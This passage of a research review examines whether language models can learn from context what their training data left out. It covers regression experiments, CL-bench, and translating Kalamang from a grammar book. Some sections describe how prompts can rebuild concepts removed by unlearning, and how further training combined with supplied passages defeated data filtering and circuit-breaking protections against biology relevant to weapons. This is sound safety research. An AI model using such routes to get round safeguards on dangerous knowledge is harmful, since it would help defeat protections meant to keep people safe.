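The two accounts are easiest to compare on simple functions, where researchers can calculate exactly what each one predicts. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers only on sequences of pairs (x, y). In each sequence, y = w·x plus some noise, and the hidden w is the task. The model has to predict y for the next x. In the experiments, x and w were lists of eight numbers, but the example below uses single, invented numbers.

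Suppose pretraining covered only two tasks, w = −1 and w = 1, and the prompt comes from a new task, w = 2. The prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model must predict y for x = 4, where the right answer is 8. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the real experiments, though these three pairs contain no noise.

A pure selector weights each task it has seen by exp(−E / (2 × 0.25)), or exp(−2E), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples. On the first pair, w = 1 predicts 1 instead of 2, so E = 1. The other task, w = −1, predicts −1, so E = 9. The weights are e⁻² and e⁻¹⁸, a ratio of nearly nine million to one, and further examples increase it. The selector therefore puts almost all its weight on w = 1 and predicts y = 4.

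A general learner treats every value of w as possible. Ridge regression is the best method if the tasks follow a bell curve around 0, and here its estimate is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25)

After the first pair this gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, and after all three it gives 28 / 14.25, or about 1.96.

| Pairs read | Selector's w | Selector's y at x = 4 | Ridge regression's w | Ridge regression's y at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
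| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.60 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.90 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.96 | 7.9 |

The selector never gets past 4, because w = 2 has a prior of zero.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of tasks in pretraining to see which method a real transformer would resemble. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the selector and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and they found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the selector if the number of tasks was below the threshold, but more like ridge regression, and so better at new tasks, if it was above.

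The transformers that could learn new tasks did slightly worse on their pretraining tasks than the selector, which is the best possible method for those tasks. Larger networks needed more pretraining tasks to reach the threshold, perhaps because they can memorise more of them.

A model can therefore give a nonzero prior to a domain that was absent from its training data. Above the threshold, the transformer acts as if its prior covered every possible w, including those it never saw. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, since both were linear functions drawn from the same distribution. This is most like a model learning about one more disease after reading about thousands, which is much easier than learning medicine from nothing.

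### Leaving out a region of tasks

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls in-context learning "true" only when a model succeeds on tasks outside its pretraining set. It describes research on how far new tasks can differ from the pretraining tasks before in-context learning fails.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this by leaving out a whole region of tasks. They again used linear functions, but made w a ten-dimensional vector of length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. They trained each transformer on tasks from a cap around one pole, then tested it on tasks at various angles from that pole.

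When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformers did well inside it and worse outside. With larger caps they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Adding noise raised the threshold to about 135°. The transformers did better than a selector confined to the cap, which could at best pick the point in the cap nearest to the new task.

In ten dimensions, the transformers generalised fully only after training on nearly the whole space of tasks. The threshold was a 120° cap, which covers about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere because most of the surface lies near the equator. Coverage can't fully explain the threshold, though, because Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

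The left-out tasks also had a lot in common with the training tasks, since the cap contained vectors pointing partly in every direction. Transformers failed in an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager, which Goddard and colleagues discuss, where the test tasks were at right angles to the training tasks. Removing one subject from the training data while keeping related ones is more like leaving out part of the sphere. If the related subjects are removed too, the case is more like the right-angle test, and context should help less.

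### Known parts in an unknown combination

Models can also fail at a task when they have learned all its parts but their training data never combined them. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers of 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of function families. The transformers selected the right family within a mixture almost perfectly. One transformer that was trained on both linear functions with 20 active coefficients and linear functions with two did about as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone.

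A transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves could fit either one alone. Given examples of a weighted sum of the two, it made reasonable predictions when one part dominated but erratic ones when both mattered. It also failed on waves of extreme frequency, which made up only about 100 of its billion training examples.

Practice at adding functions together may have been what was missing. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. The first also trained on sin 3x, and the second on sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both fitted the single functions almost perfectly.

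The researchers then gave both transformers 30 to 40 examples of a sum of all four functions, which neither had seen before. The average squared error was 0.184 for the transformer that had never seen a sum and 0.0007 for the one that had, compared with 0.359 for random guessing. Training on sums of one pair of functions had taught the second transformer something about sums in general. Zhang and colleagues call this generalising within a type of problem but not between types. Both transformers did well on sin x plus cos x, though. Products were harder to learn than sums, and results improved as training included more of them.

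Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a language model pretrained on a very large body of text, to fit functions. It learned new combinations of functions in context only if its fine-tuning had included a few other combinations. Pretraining on text alone hadn't taught it to combine functions from numerical examples.

Their evidence from more practical tasks is weaker. They fine-tuned one version of LLaMA-2 on requests that needed a single software tool, and another on a mixture that included requests needing several. Adding examples of multi-tool requests to the context raised accuracy on those requests by 2.2 points for the single-tool version, from 24.1% to 26.3%, and by 3.0 points for the mixed version. The single-tool version therefore got most of the benefit, even though its fine-tuning had included no multi-tool requests.

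### Rebuilding a removed concept

In *UnUnlearning*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what is left in a model after a developer has removed a concept. They divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, the concepts defined from those units. In their example, the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. The theorems are cat (an animal with ears, eyes and a tail), tiger (a big, striped cat) and zebra (something big and striped that gallops).

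Suppose a developer removes the concept "tiger" so thoroughly that the model is identical to one never trained on text about tigers. The model still has the concept "cat", along with "big" and "striped", which it needs to represent zebras. If a user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "striped", which would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict in chemistry, where a developer may want a model to help with school essays but not with weapons.

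Their formal claim is that the right prompt makes a model without the concept produce about the same outputs as the original model does without that prompt. The restricted model's open-book score then equals its twin's closed-book score, so S is about 1, though G could still be large.

The paper reports no experiments, and its example is easy because the concept has a short, complete definition that the user already knows. A user who didn't know the definition would have to find it elsewhere or get the model to work it out.

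A definition also leaves out most of what matters for planning. A model told only that a tiger is a big, striped cat could identify one from a description, but it would have no information about how a tiger behaves when someone approaches it. It might also infer from what it has learned about cats that tigers avoid water, when in fact they swim well. More text could correct this, but it would have to describe how tigers behave as well as define them.

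### Whether the two sides conflict

The tiger argument is compatible with the zero-prior argument because the model has to apply a definition, not select "tiger" from concepts it already knows, and its pretraining data contains plenty of definitions. "Zebra" is already a combination of features, so "tiger" is a new combination of a familiar kind. But a line plus a wave is an unfamiliar kind of combination for a transformer trained only on separate lines and waves.

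*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) makes a similar theoretical distinction for long tasks that are missing from pretraining but can be broken down into subtasks that are present. A model can't select the complete task, but it can carry out the familiar subtasks one after another. Errors accumulate along the way. For example, if each of 20 steps has at most a 1% chance of going wrong, adding those chances gives at most a 20% chance of any error.

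Tong and colleagues' result applies to tasks for which a suitable plan exists, but someone still has to find that plan. A user who knows the domain can write it into the prompt, so the model only has to carry out familiar steps. Otherwise, the model must work out how to break the task down itself, and it may need knowledge of the domain to do that.

Joining familiar steps together may also be hard. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that known parts can recombine consistently, provided that wherever a new prompt brings several parts together, training has already shown a way for them to fit. In its experiments, the researchers withheld basic skills from training and then tried to restore the lost ability. Adding the skills back one at a time wasn't enough for deeper combinations, and the models also needed worked examples that combined them. This agrees with what Zhang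 and colleagues found for sums.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds few-shot error on test tasks that come from a different distribution than the pretraining tasks. It also discusses work by Kwon and colleagues, who suggest that a model may appear to succeed on new tasks when those tasks are compatible with structures from its pretraining.

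Related evidence comes from further training, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks helped even when the test problems had a different structure, but helped only modestly when they required a new skill, such as computing in several dimensions. If further training on combinations does little to supply a missing skill, a few examples of combinations in a prompt are unlikely to do more.

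For a restricted model, this suggests that context will help most when the remaining data contains both the parts of the missing domain and examples of people combining such parts in similar ways. Rathi and Radford's medical filter left biology in the data, so a prompt could explain a drug in terms of cells and enzymes. If they had removed biology too, the prompt would have had to explain the biology first. It's often hard to tell in advance whether the remaining data is close enough to the missing domain. The training data of the talkie model with a 1930 cutoff presumably includes algebra and recipes, but we can't tell from theory whether these are similar enough to computer programs for the model to learn programming from a prompt.

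### How far small transformers are a guide to large models

The function experiments may understate what large language models can do. Most of the transformers in them were tiny and had trained only on numbers. They couldn't follow an instruction in words, such as to add a line to a wave, and they had to produce each answer in one pass. A language model can read an explanation and write out intermediate results, as the step-by-step approach of Tong and colleagues requires. It can also call a program that fits the curve. Its pretraining covers far more kinds of task, and in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the variety of pretraining tasks determined whether more training helped with new ones.

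Yadlowsky and colleagues say it is unclear how their findings carry over to natural language. They tried to train a version of their model that read numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but could not get its error down. The fine-tuned LLaMA-3 is the closest they come to testing a large model. Its results suggest that size and training on a lot of text don't automatically remove the limit, but it too had to infer the combinations from numerical examples, without an explanation in words.

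The same experiments may also make in-context learning look too easy. Their transformers trained almost entirely on prompts in the same format as the test. The tasks were also small enough for a prompt to specify completely, since ten noise-free examples normally determine a linear function with ten coefficients. A prompt of that length could not determine how patients respond to treatment. The researcher also generated every example, whereas a model doing in-context reinforcement learning has to find informative examples through its own actions.

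Finally, these experiments measure only how well a model predicts. A model might learn a rule from its context well enough to answer most questions about it, but still choose a bad plan because its small errors add up over a long sequence of actions.

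## Testing with documents: facts and rules supplied as text

Models more often have to answer from documents than from lists of numbers, as when a user attaches a report or a search tool finds a page. O'Brien and colleagues came close to a full four-score test with documents by testing both their filtered models and the unfiltered twin with and without a passage on the missing subject.

### Filtering out a branch of biology

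O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To measure that knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover related but harmless biology as a proxy.

Their filter has two stages, so that most documents need only a quick check. The researchers first had a language model extract technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. The other 8% went to a small classifier that the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 documents to distinguish the target subject from general biology and everything else. Applying both stages to all the data added less than 1% to the training compute. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, including harmless ones.

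Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist writing. The filtered models read some documents twice, so that they trained on as much text as the twin. Their closed-book scores, in percent, were:

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the twin) | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
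| Term list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the options were hidden, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on this test. They scored about 10 points higher when the options were visible, probably because the wording of the options still contained clues to the right answer, even though the researchers had removed the questions that were easiest to guess.

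One of their failed experiments gives another reason to be cautious about such scores. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers so that the biology was wrong, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected the models to know even less, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology, though false, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A passage in the context might do the same, which would raise S even if the passage taught the model no biology.

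The unfiltered twin's score is low too, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on the full public test. The strictest filter therefore lowered the score by only 7.6 points with the options shown and 11.9 with them hidden, even though that was nearly everything the twin had learned about the subject.

During 10,000 steps of further training on papers about the missing subject, the filtered models mostly regained less knowledge of it than models with other protections. Earlier researchers had consistently undone those other protections within several hundred steps. The extra training used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount in the models' earlier training, and the researchers who ran it say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. However, the collection included papers used to write the test questions, and the models were trained on it twice.

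O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works here because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Researchers who filtered out toxic text had less success, and some of their models were easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Being rude doesn't take precise knowledge, and planning may not either, since people weigh options and put steps in order in all sorts of writing. If so, filtering out one subject removes facts that a plan needs but leaves most of the general ability to plan.

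### The answer on the page

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the same collection of papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book condition, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book condition.

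The filtered models and the twin all did well with the abstract, so G is probably small. S is probably well above 1, as in the invented example where the context contained the answers. The researchers published the scores as a bar chart without printed values, so readers can't calculate S or G exactly. If the closed-book gap on these questions was also about 7.6 points and the abstract raised a filtered model's score by 40 points, S would be 40 / 7.6, or about 5.3.

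The result does show that models trained on the filtered data could still read about the subject. They were small and not trained to follow instructions, but they could read a technical abstract well enough to pick out the answer. The general biology left in the training data may have helped them with the vocabulary.

The test is much weaker evidence of competence, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A person with no medical training can read the abstract of a drug trial and say which of four drugs lowered blood pressure the most, but couldn't choose a drug for a patient who has kidney disease and takes two other medicines. The test also gave each model the right abstract, one at a time, and asked for a single answer.

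For an isolated fact, though, context seems to be a far more efficient source than further training. After two training passes through the literature, the filtered models still lacked much of the missing knowledge, but a single abstract in context was enough for them to answer a question about it. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different questions, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A model can copy a fact from its context after reading it once, whereas to recall the fact later without the text, it has to store it in its weights, which usually takes many repetitions.

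The context does have to contain the fact. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 worked questions and answers on the subject in the prompt, without an abstract, the filtered models still scored below the twin. Answers to other questions can show a model how to respond, but they rarely include the fact it lacks.

### Circuit breaking impairs reading as well as recall

O'Brien and colleagues also trained some of their filtered models further with circuit breaking. This method keeps a model's internal activity on harmless text unchanged, but pushes its activity on text about the target subject in a direction unrelated to the original one.

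These models did badly on the open-book questions, even though the passages contained the answers. A developer can therefore limit what a model takes from its context, at least for a while. Filtering the pretraining data alone didn't have this effect, so the limit came from changing how the model processes a subject. Combining further training on the subject with open-book passages defeated every defence the researchers tested.

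Circuit breaking removes an ability that is sometimes worth keeping. A biologist with a legitimate reason to ask could use a model that reads papers well but recalls nothing from them, as long as the company running it controls who gets the papers.

### CL-bench: putting a long document to use

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench, a test whose tasks can't be solved by finding one sentence in the context. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Specialists wrote or assembled each context to contain knowledge that models hadn't acquired in pretraining. They invented some of it, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, and made some by altering real material, such as a scientific definition. The rest came from obscure or very recent sources. A context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The average input is about 10,000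 tokens long, and the longest is 65,000.

Dou and colleagues checked that the material was new by testing GPT-5.1 without the contexts, and it solved 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among the ten models they tested. The models all date from 2025 and developers have released stronger ones since, so these scores shouldn't be taken as a ceiling.

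| What the context provides | GPT-5.1 (%) | Average of the ten models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 25 | 18 |
| A system of rules | 24 | 17 |
| Procedures to carry out | 24 | 19 |
| Data or a simulation | 18 | 12 |
| All tasks | 24 | 17 |

An increase from almost nothing to 24% is clear evidence against the strict bound for tasks of this kind. The models took something from the context that they didn't have before and used it in tasks that require more than quoting, though they failed at least three times out of four.

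Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the fourth category to the difficulty of induction. The model has to work out a law from measurements or act inside a simulated system, whereas in the other three categories it applies rules stated in the context. This explanation is reasonable, but it only partly fits the detailed results. GPT-5.1 solved 31% of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score, but only 17% of those based on observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulations. The category also had the longest inputs, averaging about 17,000 tokens compared with 8,000 to 12,000 in the others, and it had only 199 tasks.

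The simulation scores are the most relevant to planning because they come from tasks where a model has to work out how a system will respond. But a model may fail such a task either because it misunderstands the system or because it loses track of the system's state partway through.

Tasks varied a lot in difficulty even when the rules were stated. All ten models solved at least 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal and regulatory provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. On unfamiliar mathematical systems, most models solved less than 15%. They also did much worse on legal tasks that involved advising someone, which requires deciding which facts matter and weighing the evidence. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on these tasks than on applying provisions.

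All the models did worse with longer contexts. Most solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, and 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on these longer contexts, solving 16%. Some of the decline may be due to harder questions, since a specialist who writes a longer rulebook probably also sets harder questions about it. Padding short contexts with irrelevant pages would show how much of the decline comes from length alone.

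This is a problem for the idea that context can replace any amount of missing training data. A restricted model needs more explanation than its twin to do the same task, so its context will usually be longer. If each added page makes the model less reliable at using the others, adding more explanation will eventually do more harm than good.

### Overlooking what the context says

Dou and colleagues classified the errors in failed answers. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of the failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% to 66% involved misusing it. The shares add up to more than 100% because many answers contained both errors. Stronger models ignored the context somewhat less often, but the best models misused it about as often as the worst.

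In one task, the context was the manual for a fictional delivery-drone system, and the model had to turn requests into commands. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and told the model to use an override that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the manual contained no such command and refused to use it. But the safe plan it offered left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which the manual described, and did not specify the drone or its destination.

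Checking the command against the manual only required looking it up, because the request named it. The request didn't mention airspace clearance. To include it, the model had to go through the plan and check what else the manual required at each step. Someone who had worked with drones for years would have done this out of habit. A twin could show whether a model pretrained on many such manuals would have done the same, but CL-bench doesn't include one.

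Letting models reason for longer didn't help much. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at a low reasoning setting and 23.7% at a high one. Kimi K2 improved the most, by an average of 5.7 points.

### Reading the 24% score

CL-bench grades each answer against a checklist, with 16.6 items on average, and counts it as a failure if it misses any item. In one case, GPT-5.2 used data on an electron's path to correctly calculate the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. It failed the task because it didn't give the units of the position data or explain an assumption about the direction of the field. Between 33% and 46% of failures involved a formatting error, often alongside other errors.

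If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, it would have about a 25% chance (0.92^16.6) of meeting every item on a typical checklist. Real items aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the context will miss several at once, so GPT-5.1 probably met less than 92% of items. But its score is still compatible with meeting most of the items on many tasks. A mostly correct answer may be useful for some tasks, such as a legal summary, but not for others, such as a drone flight where the missed item is airspace clearance.

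Without a twin, we also can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing pretraining. If a twin pretrained on the fictional laws and manuals solved 90% of the tasks closed-book, S would be (23.7 − 0.9) / (90 − 0.9), or about 0.26. If it solved only 30% because it also forgot units and skipped conditions, S would be about 0.78. Dou and colleagues have no human scores either. They point out that the specialists who wrote the material can't be unbiased subjects, and that people from outside the field may lack the background to follow it.

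When altered material changes a definition that an ordinary model learned in pretraining, the model may revert to the old one. A restricted model that never learned the old definition can't make that mistake, so it could even beat its ordinary twin on these tasks.

### Later versions of the test

Results from the two successors to *CL-bench* suggest that unfamiliar subject matter is only part of the problem. *CL-bench Life* (2026) tested ten leading models on 405 tasks that use messy everyday material, such as group chats and scattered personal records. The best model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%.

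A model trained on ordinary text is familiar with group chats and lacks only the particulars, such as who changed the date of a dinner and who never replied. Yet the models did no better on group chats than on the laws of invented countries. The two tests may not be equally hard, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but much of the failure on CL-bench seems to come from long, cluttered contexts, which would be hard for a model to handle whatever its pretraining data contained.

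*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines where models fail to use context. It adds images, maps and tables to the contexts and sorts its 3,443 tasks into three levels according to what the context has to supply. At the lowest level, the model only has to find and combine evidence, for example to plan a route on a subway map. At the middle level, it has to apply a method it already knows to new information. At the highest level, it has to learn something new from the context, such as a rule or a scientific conclusion.

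One of the middle-level tasks shows why this distinction is useful for restricted models. The model reads a company's financial report and calculates the return on equity, which is the profit relative to what the shareholders own. The standard formula is

return on equity = net profit margin × asset turnover × equity multiplier

If a company's profit margin is 8%, its yearly sales are 1.5 times its assets, and its assets are twice its equity, then its return on equity is 0.08 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.24, or 24%. An ordinary model needs only the three numbers from the report, because the formula was in its training data. A model whose training data left out accounting would also need the formula and an explanation of its terms, which would move the task from the middle level to the top one.

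The best overall score among the six models that Wei and colleagues tested was 0.28 out of 1. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, did best at finding evidence and at learning new knowledge, while Qwen3.5-Plus did best at applying new information. These abilities therefore seem at least partly separate, and a good score for looking things up is a poor predictor of how much a model can learn. Some failures come from misreading images, so the overall score doesn't apply directly to text-only contexts.

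### Knowing what to search for

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the material it needed, but a deployed model with a search tool usually has to find it. Dou and colleagues observe that tests with tools rarely show whether a model failed because it searched badly or because it couldn't learn from what it found. This matters a lot for a restricted model, which may not know enough about the missing subject to know what to look for.

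Rathi and Radford's filtered medical models suggest how looking things up could go wrong. A model that recognises medical text but struggles to tell neurology from infectious disease might decide to look up a health question, then open the wrong page without noticing. One of the filtered models blamed botulism on bullying, so it would have had no reason to search for bacteria.

A model that doesn't know a subject's vocabulary can still search for the subject if the question names it. The model can copy the word "botulism" into a search engine without understanding it, and the first page it opens will probably mention toxins and contaminated food, which are better terms for its next search. The search engine makes up for some of what the model doesn't know, but the model needs a few extra queries to find the missing vocabulary.

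Planning tasks often don't name the knowledge they depend on. Suppose a manager asks a model trained only on text from before 1913 to speed up an office's bookkeeping. The model might search for faster adding machines or better ways to divide the work between clerks. It wouldn't search for a spreadsheet, because neither the request nor anything it has read mentions one. A modern search engine might return a page about accounting software anyway, but the model would then have to recognize that this page was more useful than the results it expected. The drone task posed the same problem on a smaller scale. The model overlooked a requirement that nobody had asked it about, even though the manual was already in its context.

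A small gap between two models with the right page in front of them can therefore become a large one when they have to search. Take two models with these invented scores:

| | Score with the right page | Score without it | Chance of finding the page | Expected score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 90 | 35 | 60% | 68 |
| Twin | 92 | 43 | 95% | 90 |

The restricted model's expected score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 35 = 68. G is 2 points when the researcher supplies the page and about 22 when the models search for themselves, though their reading ability hasn't changed. The problem grows with the number of documents a task requires. If the searches are independent, a model with an 80% chance of finding each of five documents has about a 33% chance of finding all five.

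Researchers could test whether the restricted model is bad at searching or at using what it finds by letting both models search freely, then rerunning the restricted model with the documents its twin found. If its score rises nearly to the twin's level, it was bad at searching, and if the score barely moves, it probably couldn't use the documents. The open-book test of O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstracts, so it covers only the second half of this experiment.

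O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may not add much. This is a fair point about facts that are easy to find. It's less convincing when the person doesn't know what to look for, because a model that knows the subject could help most by suggesting where to start. A model trained without the subject would struggle to do that. An expert can make up for this by naming the right documents in the prompt, so leaving a subject out of pretraining will probably hold back novices more than experts.

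## Testing whether a skill can be learned from a textbook or a few examples

Facts are probably the easiest part of a missing domain to supply in context. You can look up a foreign word in a dictionary, but translating well takes years of practice, and so does programming. Researchers have used translation and programming to test what models can learn from context. Both skills have textbooks, and a computer can score the results.

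### Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has hardly any written text, so language models have had almost no chance to learn it in pretraining. But a linguist has written a 500-page grammar of it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used the grammar to build Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using the material in its context. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, lists that material as the grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 translated sentence pairs.

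No model is known to have learned Kalamang in pretraining, so we can't compare a model that learns it in context with one that was trained on it. The closest substitute is the benchmark's human baseline, the score of a person who was not fluent in Kalamang and took the same test. This baseline helps interpret a low model score, which could mean either that the model learned badly or that no one could learn very much from the book.

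In 2024, Google repeated the test with Gemini 1.5, whose million-token context window can hold the whole book. The two studies suggested that a model could learn to translate a new language by reading a grammar book.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, pointed out several weaknesses in this evidence. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The human translator could keep learning from the test sentences, and Google had this same person, who wasn't fluent, rate both Gemini's translations and their own. The book also contains over a thousand translated example sentences alongside its explanations, so a good score doesn't show whether the model learned from the explanations or the examples.

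### Separating the examples from the explanations

Many of the book's examples come with a gloss, a word-by-word analysis. The gloss for "bal se sor=at na", roughly "the dog ate the fish", identifies "bal" as dog, "sor" as fish, "at" as a marker for the object and "na" as consume. A reader could guess from this one example that the verb comes after the object. The book's explanations describe such patterns in technical prose for linguists.

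Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model. They scored 100 translations in each direction with chrF++, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shares with a correct one.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
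| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few of the book's examples, chosen to match the words in each sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's examples, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

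The explanations helped when Gemini had nothing else. But the word list, at about a ninth of the length, helped more with translation into Kalamang and about as much with translation into English. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations fitted this pattern too, which suggests that Gemini mainly benefited from the Kalamang words quoted in them. A description of the language's grammatical features with no Kalamang text left the scores at 10.8 and 13.9, barely different from those with no material.

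So most of what Gemini learned from the book was vocabulary, which is a collection of facts. It could already translate, and it applied that skill to the new words.

Aycock and colleagues report no evidence that the model used grammatical explanations to translate. This seems right for translation into English, where the whole book did no better than its examples alone. The evidence is less clear for translation into Kalamang, where the whole book beat its examples by 3.6 points. The researchers attribute this gap to the extra vocabulary, and it shrank to 0.7 points when they laid out the examples neatly with their glosses. But glosses are themselves a kind of grammatical explanation, and the neat examples scored 7.1 points higher with them than without. Grammar would plausibly help more when translating into Kalamang, since the model already knows how to form an English sentence but has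 to choose the endings for a Kalamang one.

The choice of material also seems to matter more than the amount. For translation into Kalamang, 800 tokens of well-chosen examples did better than the entire book. The examples still have to be chosen, which the researchers' software did here by matching words.

### Comparisons with known languages and with further training

Models have probably read at least some Nepali and Guarani, so results in these languages suggest how a twin might perform when given a grammar book. Gemini's score for translating Guarani into English fell from 41.3 without help to 38.7 with a Guarani grammar in its context, and its score for translating English into Guarani fell from 26.6 to 22.2. With Nepali, the book made little difference. If a Kalamang twin showed the same pattern, it would gain nothing from the book, and any remaining gap between the two models would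 come from what the restricted model had failed to learn.

Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a small translation model, on the sentence pairs from the grammar. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English. With the same pairs in its context, Gemini scored 26.6 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English. Each model did better in one direction, so learning from context was roughly as effective as fine-tuning. The models are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the scores are low partly because models can learn little from 1,200 sentences.

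A model's general ability also makes a large difference. The book's examples raised Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang by about 20 points, but raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, by only 7.

Translation may also be the wrong test for a grammar book, so Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence over a copy with its words rearranged. In the other, it had to write the glosses. Gemini again did better on both tasks with the book's examples than with its explanations, by up to 18 points when picking sentences. Adding the description of grammatical features to the examples gave the best results overall. The researchers take this as a sign that models can use grammar in the right form, but for glosses the description improved accuracy by only 0.7 points on a test of 447 words.

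### Later work on learning a language in context

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a 2024 model, and a stronger one might make better use of explanations. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which adding grammatical information still didn't improve translation, and asking the model to reason step by step made it worse. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) notes that Tanzer and colleagues had already found translated sentences to be critical. The paper uses formal grammars that generate matching sentences in two languages, so researchers can produce as many test sentences as they need.

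Models may be bad at using grammar books because they have had little practice. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trained a model to translate from prompts containing dictionary entries, sentence pairs and a grammar passage, then tested it on several languages unrelated to those in its training, including Kalamang. The paper credits this training with bringing out an ability to learn new languages from context. This would fit the experiments with mathematical functions, in which a transformer handled a new sum far better after practising on other sums. If practice does help, a developer who filtered out one language would have to consider how well the model had learned to study languages in general.

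Other researchers use the Kalamang materials to test ways of storing a text in a model's weights, as in *SIEVE* (2026).

### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Python and programming are both new to talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, whereas Gemini had only Kalamang to learn, not translation itself. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens from sources such as books, newspapers, patents and court rulings. Its twin, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, was trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages that includes computer code.

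Levine and colleagues tested a series of such pairs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Training compute varied by a factor of roughly 1,000 across the series. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the start of a new function and a description of what it should do. The model had to write the rest.

They scored the models by pass@100, the percentage of problems a model would solve at least once in 100 tries. This is a generous measure. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

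1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

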